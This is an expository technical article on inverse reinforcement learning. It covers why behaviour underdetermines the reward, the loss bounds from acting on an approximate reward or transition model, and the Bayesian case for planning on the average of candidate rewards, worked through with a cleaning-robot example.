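# Combining policies from several plausible rewards, and the loss from acting on an approximate reward, in inverse reinforcement learning

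## Rewards, policies and why behaviour does not fix the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. It suits tasks that people can do easily but cannot easily score, such as walking or driving. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that car makers can learn cheaply from the way their customers drive.

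Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the cost it was minimising. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to infer utility functions from choices. Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in 1998. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave three algorithms and characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that this set is large and some of the rewards in it are useless.

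### A robot in two rooms

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after each action, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ below 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count less. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state.

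Suppose a cleaning robot starts in a hall next to a kitchen. In either room it can stay or move to the other. Cleaning the kitchen earns 1 per step, cleaning the hall earns 0.2, and moving earns nothing. Let γ be 0.9.

| State and action | Reward | Occupancy, "go to the kitchen and stay" | Occupancy, "stay in the hall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall, move | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, stay | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
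| Kitchen, move | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. A robot that goes to the kitchen and stays there collects 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while one that stays in the hall collects 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2. The loss, or regret, of a policy is the best achievable value under the true reward minus the policy's value under that reward. No policy does better than 9, so staying in the hall has a loss of 7. The quantity 1/(1−γ), here 10, is the effective horizon, and it equals the value of a reward of 1 on every step forever.

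The last two columns of the table hold occupancy measures. The occupancy measure d(s,a) of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair:

d(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the policy is in s and takes a at step t).

The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to 1. To connect occupancy with value, write the value as a sum over time steps and then collect the terms that belong to the same state-action pair:

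V = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍s,a₎ P(s,a at step t) r(s,a) = Σ₍s,a₎ r(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ P(s,a at step t) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ₍s,a₎ d(s,a) r(s,a).

A policy's value is therefore the inner product of its occupancy measure and the reward, divided by 1−γ. For the robot that goes to the kitchen, the inner product is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and dividing by 1−γ = 0.1 gives the 9 found above.

This identity is widely used in the field because it separates the reward from the set of achievable occupancy measures, which depends only on the transitions, the starting state and the discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard description of this set as a polytope, a convex body with flat sides. Finding an optimal policy then means finding the point of the polytope that lies furthest in the direction of r, so an error in the reward changes the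 direction but not the polytope.

### Three models of the expert

A learner who watches an expert needs an assumption about how the expert's choices depend on the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that most current algorithms use one of three such assumptions.

The oldest of the three assumptions about the expert, used by Ng and Russell, is that the expert follows an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible value. The other two allow for noise, and both rely on action values. The optimal action value Q\*(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the hall, Q\* is 9 for moving and 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 for staying.

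A Boltzmann expert picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s,a)/β), so better actions are more likely but every action is possible. A larger β makes its choices more random. With β = 1, the expert in the hall moves about 67% of the time and stays about 33%.

An entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus at each step, equal to λ times the entropy of its choice of action, where entropy measures how random the choice is. Its policy has the same exponential form, with λ in place of β, but the action values inside the exponential include future bonuses and account for the expert's own later randomness. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes. An optimal traveller takes the faster route, but one who sometimes misses connections may prefer the direct train, and the entropy-regularised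 model roughly captures that caution. Gleave and Toyer note that the model also lets a learner attribute the expert's mistakes to chance, so that imperfect demonstrations do not contradict every reward worth considering.

None of the three describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate found that even a mildly wrong assumption about the discount factor or the transitions can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The ambiguity described next remains even when the model of the expert is correct and the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

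### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The feasible set contains all rewards consistent with the observed behaviour under an assumed model of how the expert chooses. The smallest interesting case has one state and two actions, a and b, with an expert who always picks a. A policy that picks a with probability p has value

(p r(a) + (1−p) r(b)) / (1−γ).

Always picking a is optimal exactly when r(a) is at least r(b), so under the optimal model the feasible set is half of the plane of reward pairs (r(a), r(b)). It contains (1, 0), (1, 0.99) and (−3, −50), as well as (0, 0), under which both actions are equally good. More observations of the expert picking a would not rule out any of these pairs, but they can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If each use of a starts to incur a penalty of 0.5, an agent with rewards (1, 0) keeps picking a, while an agent with rewards (1,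 0.99) switches to b.

Noise in the expert's choices narrows down the possible rewards. Suppose either kind of noisy expert, with β or λ known to be 1, picks a 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so the gap r(a) − r(b) must be ln 9, about 2.2, and the half-plane of possible rewards shrinks to a line. But the inferred gap scales with the noise parameter, so a learner who assumed a value of 2 would infer a gap twice as large from the same data.

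The general case has the same structure. For an optimal expert, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate Ng and Russell's characterisation as an explicit recipe. In its discounted form it runs as follows. Choose any function V over states and any non-negative penalties A(s,a), and set

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − A(s,a),

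with the penalty applying only to actions the expert never takes, and s′ standing for the next state. Every reward built this way makes the expert optimal: the expert's own actions are worth exactly V(s), and any other action is worth V(s) minus its penalty. Setting V and A to zero gives the zero reward. Since finding one feasible reward is therefore trivial, Zhao and colleagues argue that the proper goal is to recover the whole set.

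For an entropy-regularised expert, Cao and colleagues proved that the feasible rewards are exactly

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the expert's probability of taking a in s, and v is any function of the state. Counting unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers. The missing n are the values v(s). In the two-room example the learner wants four numbers and can observe two.

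These sets are also unbounded, since the recipes accept functions of any size. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider only bounded subsets, because the worst-case loss over an unbounded feasible set can be infinite for every policy. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows the reward that has the same value everywhere, which is equally uninformative. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, pick one member of the set by convention, using a least-squares rule. They note that this does not remove the ambiguity.

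### Harmless changes, and what happens when the dynamics change

Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it does not change the ranking of policies. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every policy's value by the same number. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1−γ) to every policy's value.

Potential shaping, which is less obvious, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Along any path, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the discounted −Φ(s) added at the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. A constant shift is the special case in which Φ is constant. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that positive scaling, shifting and potential shaping, alone or combined, are the only changes that are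 safe in general. Any other change can make a suboptimal policy look best unless one knows more about the particular MDP.

If Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, the robot earns 4.5 instead of 0 for moving to the kitchen, and 0.5 instead of 1 for staying there. Going to the kitchen is still worth 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, and staying in the hall is still worth 2.

The ambiguity is mostly tolerable for a learner that only needs to act well where the expert acted. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion for all three expert models, as long as the environment stays the same. For the optimal model, this relies on the expert taking each optimal action at least some of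 the time, which rules out the zero reward whenever the expert always avoids some action.

Storing a shaped reward as a table can lead to the wrong policy if the dynamics (the transition probabilities) change. Suppose the learner's table gives 4.5 for moving in the hall, and then someone locks the kitchen door, so that moving leaves the robot where it was. Under the true reward the robot should clean the hall, for a value of 2, but under the stored table it should push at the locked door forever, because each push earns a reward of 4.5. The true value of doing so is zero. The error arises because the table averages over next states using the old transition probabilities, a conversion that Skalse and Abate warn is valid for only one transition function. Recomputing the shaping term from the room the robot ends up in would have avoided it.

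Inference from behaviour leaves this kind of freedom. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for fixed dynamics, entropy-regularised behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on state-action pairs that the expert never visits. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a stronger negative result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value under the new ones. The proof relies on this dependence on the next state, so the result is less of a concern for anyone who can justify a simpler form of reward.

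Two remedies change the problem instead of the algorithm. The first is to learn a disentangled reward, which *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines as one that gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a chosen set. The paper restricts the learned reward to depend only on the current state, and its method also requires conditions on the dynamics. The second is to observe the expert in another environment. Cao and colleagues showed that observing an entropy-regularised expert under two sufficiently different transition functions or discount factors determines its reward up to a constant.

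### Two questions about acting on an uncertain reward

Often neither remedy is available, and the learner must act on a reward that is at best close to the true one. The usual measure of closeness is the sup-norm distance ε, the largest absolute difference between two rewards over all state-action pairs. If the learner estimates the reward for the kitchen as 0.9 and for the hall as 0.3, and has every other reward right, ε is 0.1. This measure is crude because it counts harmless changes. The shaped reward above subtracts 5 for leaving the kitchen, so it is at distance 5 from the original, yet it ranks every policy identically. Other distances ignore such changes.

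An agent can do very badly by optimising a reward that is close to the true one. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an MDP with three states, in which policies are judged by average reward per step. The true reward is 0 in an ordinary state, −1 in a stepping-stone state, and a large amount M in a goal state that the agent can reach only rarely. Suppose the approximate reward differs only in the stepping-stone state, where it is M/20. When M is large and the goal is rare enough, the best policy for the approximate reward stays in the stepping-stone state forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. The error is small compared with M but large compared with the average reward that any policy can obtain, which is the comparison that matters.

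The other question is whether a learner with several candidate rewards, meaning rewards it still regards as plausible, can combine their policies without losing more than it would by acting on a single close candidate. Many methods avoid this question by optimising an arbitrary feasible reward. Lazzati and Metelli call these methods "best-case" because they work well if the arbitrary choice is right, and cite experiments in which the methods often fail in new settings.

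The learner has four main alternatives. It can average the candidate rewards, weighted by their plausibility, and optimise the average. It can guard against the worst candidate by choosing the policy with the highest minimum value, or the smallest maximum loss, across the candidates. It can combine the policies, either by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout, or by building a new policy that takes its action in each state from one of them. Or it can act only where the candidates agree, and otherwise ask for guidance or fall back on a safe default. If one candidate favours cleaning the hall and another favours pushing at the locked door, these approaches can lead the robot to behave quite differently.

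## How a limit on the largest reward error limits the loss

A learner with a single learned reward can plan as though that reward were correct. Its loss then depends on how far the learned reward lies from the true one. Suppose the two differ by at most ε at every state-action pair, and the learner knows the transition probabilities. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward then has a loss of at most

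2ε/(1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) converts an error per step into an error in total value. The factor 2 appears because the learner can both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks. If several candidate rewards lie within ε of the true reward, the bound holds for each one, which makes it a natural benchmark for methods that combine them.

### The proof

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. Let V(π) be the value of a policy π under r, and V̂(π) its value under r̂. Let π\* be an optimal policy for r and π̂ an optimal policy for r̂.

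Start with a single policy and ask how much its value changes when r̂ replaces r. The policy's occupancy measure d depends on the transitions and not on the reward, so it stays the same, and

V(π) − V̂(π) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ₍s,a₎ d(s,a) (r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)).

The shares d(s,a) are non-negative and add up to 1, which makes the sum a weighted average of the reward errors. Every error lies between −ε and ε, so their average does too. The value of any one policy therefore changes by at most ε/(1−γ).

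With the cleaning robot's estimates of 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the hall, ε is 0.1, so a policy's value can change by at most 0.1 × 10 = 1. The value of staying in the hall rises by the full amount, from 2 to 3, because that policy spends all its time on a state-action pair whose reward is wrong by 0.1. The value of going to the kitchen falls by only 0.9, from 9 to 8.1, because that policy spends a tenth of its discounted time moving between rooms, and the robot's estimate of the reward for moving is correct.

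The loss compares two policies, π\* and π̂, under the true reward. Adding and subtracting the value of each policy under the learned reward splits the loss into three terms:

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned reward undervalues the best policy, and the last is the amount by which it overvalues the chosen one. Both are differences between one policy's values under the two rewards, so each is at most ε/(1−γ). The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is optimal under r̂. Adding the three limits shows that the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

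This decomposition is standard when an agent plans in an approximate model. *CyberWorld* (2026), for example, uses it to limit the loss of agents trained in a learned simulation to defend computer networks.

The middle bracket also shows what to do about imperfect planning. Large problems rarely allow an exact optimum, so suppose that π̂ falls short of the best value under the learned reward by at most η. The middle bracket is then at most η instead of zero, and the loss is at most

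2ε/(1−γ) + η.

The horizon does not multiply η, because η is already an amount of total value.

The theorem can also guarantee zero loss. Starting in the hall, the robot has three distinct deterministic routines: go to the kitchen and stay (value 9), stay in the hall (value 2), or move back and forth forever (value 0). The second-best routine loses 7. The theorem limits the loss to 2ε/(1−γ) = 20ε, so if ε is below 0.35, every optimal policy for the learned reward loses less than 7, and the robot must go to the kitchen. With the estimates above, 20ε is only 2, so the errors in the reward cause no loss.

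### Why the constant cannot be smaller

An MDP with one state and two actions proves that no constant smaller than 2 works in general. Action a has a true reward of 0.5 + ε and action b a true reward of 0.5 − ε, while the learned reward is 0.5 for both, so each error is ε. The two actions tie under the learned reward, so always taking b is an optimal policy under it. That policy loses 2ε on every step, for a total discounted loss of exactly 2ε/(1−γ).

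The example hardly depends on breaking the tie in favour of b. Raising the true and learned rewards of b by the same tiny amount makes the learner strictly prefer b, and its loss can still be as close to 2ε/(1−γ) as one likes. The original learned reward is also plausible, because it is constant and a constant reward belongs to the feasible set of every optimal expert.

The robot's loss can reach the bound too, at the threshold of 0.35. Suppose its learned rewards are 0.65 for cleaning the kitchen, 0.55 for cleaning the hall and −0.35 for either move. Under the learned reward, going to the kitchen is then worth −0.35 + 0.9 × 0.65 × 10 = 5.5, and staying in the hall is also worth 0.55 × 10 = 5.5. If the robot breaks this tie by staying in the hall, it loses 7, which equals the bound 2ε/(1−γ).

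Both examples require the learned reward to be too low by ε everywhere the best policy goes and too high by ε everywhere the chosen policy goes. If the two policies spend equal time on a state-action pair, the error there affects both values equally and cancels. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) uses this cancellation to derive a bound that weights each error by the difference between the two policies' visits. The plain bound doesn't account for the pattern of errors, so it often overestimates the loss, but a learner that knows only ε cannot improve on it.

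### How large the bound is

With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 1/(1−γ). The bound divided by this maximum is 2ε for any discount factor. The table gives the figures for ε = 0.01.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Limit on the loss | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

A longer horizon therefore makes the possible loss larger in absolute terms but not as a share of the maximum. Each step adds an error of at most ε, and these errors do not compound because a reward error on one step does not affect which state comes next.

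A small share of the maximum can still be a large share of the difference between the best and worst policies, as in Van Roy's stepping-stone example. Applied to average reward, the same argument limits the loss in that example to M/10 + 2 per step, where M is the reward in the goal state. This limit is correct but useless, because the difference between the best and worst policies is much smaller.

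In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) warn that when a task's only purpose is to reach a goal, a small enough discount factor can give almost the same value to a policy that heads straight for the goal and one that never gets there. For example, if the goal is 50 steps away, the reward on arrival is 1, and γ = 0.9, the best policy has a value of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. An agent that never arrives therefore loses only about 0.005. An ε of 0.0003 already permits a loss of 0.006, so the bound does not rule out an agent that never reaches the goal. Singh and Yee therefore advise choosing the rewards and the discount factor carefully. In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer does not choose the true reward and so can apply this advice only to the discount factor.

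### Errors in the value function cost more

The theorem has an older relative that looks nearly identical and limits something else. Singh and Yee assume that the agent knows the rewards and transitions but has only an approximation of the optimal value function, which gives the value of each state under optimal behaviour. The agent follows a greedy policy, meaning that in each state it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted approximate value of the next state. If the approximation is within ε_V of the truth at every state, the greedy policy loses at most

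2γε_V/(1−γ).

Their proof looks at the state where the loss L is largest. Suppose an optimal policy would take action a there and the greedy policy takes b. Then b looks at least as good as a under the approximate values. Those values may be too high by up to ε_V for the states that follow b and too low by up to ε_V for those that follow a. Both errors are discounted by one step, so b is actually worse than a by at most 2γε_V. After taking b, the agent loses at most L more, also discounted by one step. This gives L ≤ 2γε_V + γL, and solving for L gives the bound. Singh and Yee credit the underlying result to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas and improve his limit by the factor γ.

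They also allow for errors in the reward. If every reward is wrong by at most ε as well, the loss is at most (2γε_V + 2ε)/(1−γ). It is tempting to apply this formula to a learned reward, but the result is much too weak. Planning with a reward that is wrong by ε can put the optimal values wrong by ε/(1−γ). Substituting this for ε_V gives

(2γε/(1−γ) + 2ε)/(1−γ) = 2ε/(1−γ)².

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this formula gives 200, twice the highest possible value, while the direct proof gives 2. The formula is weak here because it treats the two kinds of error as unrelated. It covers values that are wrong in any pattern, including patterns that no reward function could produce. But the values a planner computes from the learned reward are exactly right for that reward, and the direct proof uses this to discard the middle bracket.

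The notation also makes the reward theorem easy to confuse with a result by Singh and Yee, who show that an agent that acts greedily on approximate action values, each wrong by at most ε, loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). The formula is the same, but this ε bounds the error in action values rather than in rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, action values can be as large as 100, so an error of 0.01 is one part in ten thousand of their range, whereas the same error in a reward is one part in a hundred.

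Bounding a policy's loss through the value function still weakens guarantees in current work. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) extend the greedy-policy bound, with the same constant 2γ/(1−γ), to agents that care about risk as well as the average outcome. They use it to convert a guarantee on values into a guarantee on policies. Because the number of samples they require grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, the conversion multiplies that number by (2γ/(1−γ))², apart from logarithmic terms. At γ = 0.99 this is a factor of about 39,000. They note that for ordinary expected reward the best known methods learn values and policies at the same rate by using the fact that the return is a plain sum of rewards, which the proof of the reward theorem also depends on.

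The value-function bound can be used in the reward theorem to limit the planning shortfall η. A planner that improves its values round by round and stops early has only approximate values for the learned reward. Singh and Yee cite a 1971 result by Evan Porteus that limits how far these are from the exact values. If one more round would change no value by more than δ, the current values are within δ/(1−γ) of the exact ones. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the planner stops when δ is 0.0001, the values are within 0.01 of the exact ones, and η is at most 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 1.98. Together with a reward error of 0.01, this brings the limit on the total loss to 3.98 out of 100.

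### When the transition model is wrong as well

The analysis so far assumes that the transition probabilities are known. If the learner must estimate them too, wrong predictions of states also cause planning errors, and a policy's occupancy measure in the learner's model differs from its occupancy measure in the world. The simulation lemma limits the combined effect of the reward and transition errors.

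Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the lemma to analyse an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. The algorithm keeps a model of the states it has visited often enough and uses it to decide whether to collect reward or explore further. They needed to know how accurate the model must be for a policy's value in the model to be close to its value in the environment. It is enough for each reward and each individual transition probability to be within α of its true value, with α of the order of (ε/(NTG))². Here ε is the permitted error in value, N is the number of states, T is the horizon and G is the largest possible return.

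The square comes from how the proof handles rare transitions. An error of α can be much larger than a small probability, so the proof sets aside all paths that use transitions with probabilities below a threshold and shows that these paths contribute little. On the remaining paths, it converts the absolute errors into relative ones. Balancing the errors from the two groups of paths gives a threshold of √α. Because of the square, the number of visits that Kearns and Singh require before the algorithm relies on its estimates for a state grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, so halving the permitted error multiplies the visits by 16.

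Later authors measured the transition error for a whole row of probabilities at once, which removes the dependence on the number of states. Let ε_R be the largest reward error. Let ε_T be the largest total difference between the true and modelled next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over all next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the modern simulation lemma limits the change in the value of any single policy to

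ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma in this form, for rewards of any size. The first term is the one already proved for reward errors alone. The second comes from errors in the transition model. A difference of ε_T means the model puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states. Being in the wrong state can reduce the return from then on by up to 1/(1−γ), and the mistake can recur at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1−γ).

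That reasoning overcounts the error. At γ = 0.99 with ε_T = 0.1 and no reward error, the lemma limits the change in value to 0.99 × 0.1/(2 × 0.0001) = 495, although no value can exceed 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) attributes this to the recursive proof, which assumes that the model can misplace another 5% of the probability on every step. The proof keeps adding error after 20 steps, even though all of the probability has been misplaced by then.

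Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the overlap, the amount of probability that the model and the world still place on the same states. The model and the world start in the same state, so the overlap begins at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it. After t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. Within the overlap, only the reward error can change the value, by at most ε_R per step. Outside it the difference is at most 1 per step. Adding these amounts over time, with discounting, gives their limit on the change in a policy's value:

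1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

For the figures above, this is 100 − 1/0.0595, or about 83. If ε_T is zero, the formula reduces to the old limit on the effect of reward errors, ε_R/(1−γ), which was already exact, so the improvement applies only to the transition part.

Lobel and Parr also prove that no better limit exists, using a world with two states. An agent stays forever in whichever state it starts, and receives a reward of 1 per step in the first state and 0 in the second. In the model, the first state gives a reward of 1 − ε_R, and the agent moves from it to the second with probability ε_T/2 per step. With the same figures as before, starting in the first state is worth 100 in the world and about 17 in the model. The possible move works like lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9405, because each step adds a chance that the rewards stop.

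The results so far concern a single policy in two models. Lobel and Parr limit the loss of the policy that is optimal in the model by using the same three-term decomposition as above, which again doubles the limit. The table compares the results for γ = 0.99 and zero reward error.

| Transition error | Simulation lemma | Tight limit | Limit on the loss (tight limit doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
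| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 166.4 |

At an error of 0.1, even the doubled tight limit exceeds 100, the largest possible loss, so it rules nothing out. It is informative only when ε_T is below 2(1−γ)/γ, about 0.02 in this case. The original lemma requires an error below half that. Lobel and Parr's correction therefore tolerates twice the error, but this is still too little to give a useful limit when planning with a crude model over a long horizon. They prove that their limit is tight for the change in a single policy's value, but whether the doubled limit is the best possible one remains open.

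The table also shows that an error in the transitions can do much more harm than an error of the same size in the reward. The loss is at most 2 for a reward error of 0.01, and at most about 66 for a transition error of 0.01. As a share of the maximum, the effect of a reward error does not depend on the horizon, while that of a transition error grows with it. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (Feng, Yin and Yang, 2019) finds the same growth in optimal action values. If two models differ by at most β in both rewards and transitions, their optimal action values differ by at most β/(1−γ)², and never by more than 1/(1−γ). The paper uses this bound to discard actions that cannot be optimal in the true environment, which reduces the number of samples needed to learn a good policy there.

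Systems with continuous states, such as robots, need a different measure of transition error, because a model can predict almost the right next state and still give a distribution that doesn't overlap with the true one. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the loss for deterministic systems of this kind, again with separate terms for reward and dynamics. The reward term is still the largest error divided by 1−γ. The dynamics term exists only if discounting outpaces the growth of small errors in position, so at γ = 0.99 the result does not cover systems in which these errors may grow by more than about 1% per step. Other work, such as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), replaces the largest transition error with an average over the state-action pairs that a policy visits.

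In inverse reinforcement learning, the limit of 2ε/(1−γ) on the loss therefore holds by itself only when the learner plans with the correct transitions. Otherwise, the transition term must be added, and it can easily be the larger of the two.

### The limit must hold at every state-action pair

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the reward error is at most ε everywhere, including at state-action pairs that never appear in the data. A learned reward can be perfect on all the observed behaviour and still be wrong by more than ε elsewhere.

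Suppose the robot's hall also opens onto a cupboard that the expert never enters. The true reward for staying in the cupboard is 0, but the learned reward is 1.1 because the demonstrations did not constrain it. Every other reward is correct. Under the learned reward, the cupboard is worth 0.9 × 1.1 × 10 = 9.9 and the kitchen only 9, so the robot goes to the cupboard and stays there. It earns nothing and loses the 9 it could have earned in the kitchen. The theorem still holds, since ε is 1.1 and the limit is 22, but a small error on the data does not guarantee a small loss.

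The trouble arises because a planner searches for the policy with the highest learned value, so it tends to favour pairs whose reward the learner has overestimated. An error in the cupboard would not matter for a policy fixed in advance unless that policy went there, but the policy that is optimal for the learned reward goes there because of the error.

Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, make the corresponding assumption explicit for a learner that works from an expert's scores. The expert scores whole trajectories instead of performing the task, and the learner fits a reward that is a weighted sum of known state features. Let δ be the largest error in the expert's scores and κ the largest error in the learner's fit to those scores. They prove by the same doubling argument that the learned policy loses at most 2(δ +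 κ). The factor 1/(1−γ) does not appear because δ and κ are already errors in the total score of a trajectory.

This guarantee holds only if the discounted feature totals of both the learned policy and the truly optimal policy lie in the convex hull of the scored trajectories' totals, meaning that each is a weighted average of those totals. For a policy outside the hull, the possible error grows with the amount of extrapolation, and if the policy's features point in a direction that no scored trajectory covers, the proof gives no limit. Burchfiel and colleagues suggest computing the bound after learning, once the designer has an estimate of the scoring error. But a learner can check the condition directly only for its own policy. Checking it for the truly optimal policy would require the true reward, unless the trajectories are varied enough that their hull contains the feature totals of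 every policy the environment allows.

Their experiments were more encouraging than the worst case. In a navigation task on a satellite image, with 1,350 states, the expert was a program that scored random trajectories and then distorted the scores by up to 100%. After only nine scored trajectories, the learned policy was almost 0.8 times as good as the optimal one. This version of the task used five terrain features, so even a few random trajectories gave the learner information about every state, which would not happen if the reward had a separate entry for each pair.

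Lindner and colleagues work with rewards of that kind, in tasks that last a fixed number of steps. They give each entry a confidence interval that narrows as the learner samples the corresponding pair. If the learner has never sampled a pair, the interval's width is the largest possible reward multiplied by the number of steps remaining. This is at least as wide as the whole range of rewards, so the interval rules out no possible reward. If even one such pair is reachable, ε is as large as that range, and 2ε/(1−γ) is twice the highest possible value.

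## The case for averaging the candidate rewards

If the data leave some rewards unconstrained, a learner cannot guarantee that any single reward it picks is close to the true one. It can instead keep many candidates and give each a probability. On the expected-value view, the learner should plan as though the probability-weighted average of the candidates were the true reward. The argument for this is a short proof that no policy has a lower expected loss than the resulting one.

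### Why the average reward minimises the expected loss

Let the candidates r₁, …, rₙ have probabilities w₁, …, wₙ, and suppose the learner must choose a policy without gathering more evidence. Write Vᵢ(π) for the value of policy π under rᵢ, and Vᵢ\* for the highest value that any policy achieves under rᵢ. The expected loss of π is

Σᵢ wᵢ (Vᵢ\* − Vᵢ(π)) = Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ\* − Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π).

The term Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ\* is the same for every policy, so the learner minimises its expected loss by maximising Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ(π). Because value is linear in the reward, that sum equals the value of π under the average reward r̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ. Any optimal policy for r̄ therefore has the lowest possible expected loss. Finding one requires solving only one ordinary planning problem, however many candidates there are.

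Suppose the cleaning robot assigns probability 0.6 to reward A, under which cleaning the kitchen earns 1 and cleaning the hall earns 0.2. It assigns probability 0.4 to reward B, under which the kitchen earns nothing and the hall earns 0.8. The average reward is 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.44 for the hall, so going to the kitchen is worth 5.4 and staying in the hall is worth 4.4. The expected losses also differ by 1. Going to the kitchen loses nothing under A and 8 under B, for an expected loss of 3.2, while staying in the hall loses 7 under A and nothing under B, for an expected loss of 4.2.

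Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved this result in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which founded the Bayesian approach to the subject. Their method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that describes the learner's beliefs before it observes the expert. It updates the prior on each observed action, using the Boltzmann model of the expert, to get a posterior. They advise against planning on the single most probable reward, because the posterior often has several peaks and the highest may not represent the others well. They also show that Ng and Russell's original algorithm amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a prior that expects most rewards to be close to zero.

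Stuart Armstrong points out in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that if an agent will learn nothing more about its reward, a probability of 0.6 that A is correct has the same effect as giving A a weight of 0.6. Any two distributions with the same average reward therefore lead to the same behaviour. The robot above acts exactly like one that is certain the kitchen earns 0.6 and the hall 0.44. This no longer holds once the agent can ask for more information, because only the uncertain robot has a reason to ask.

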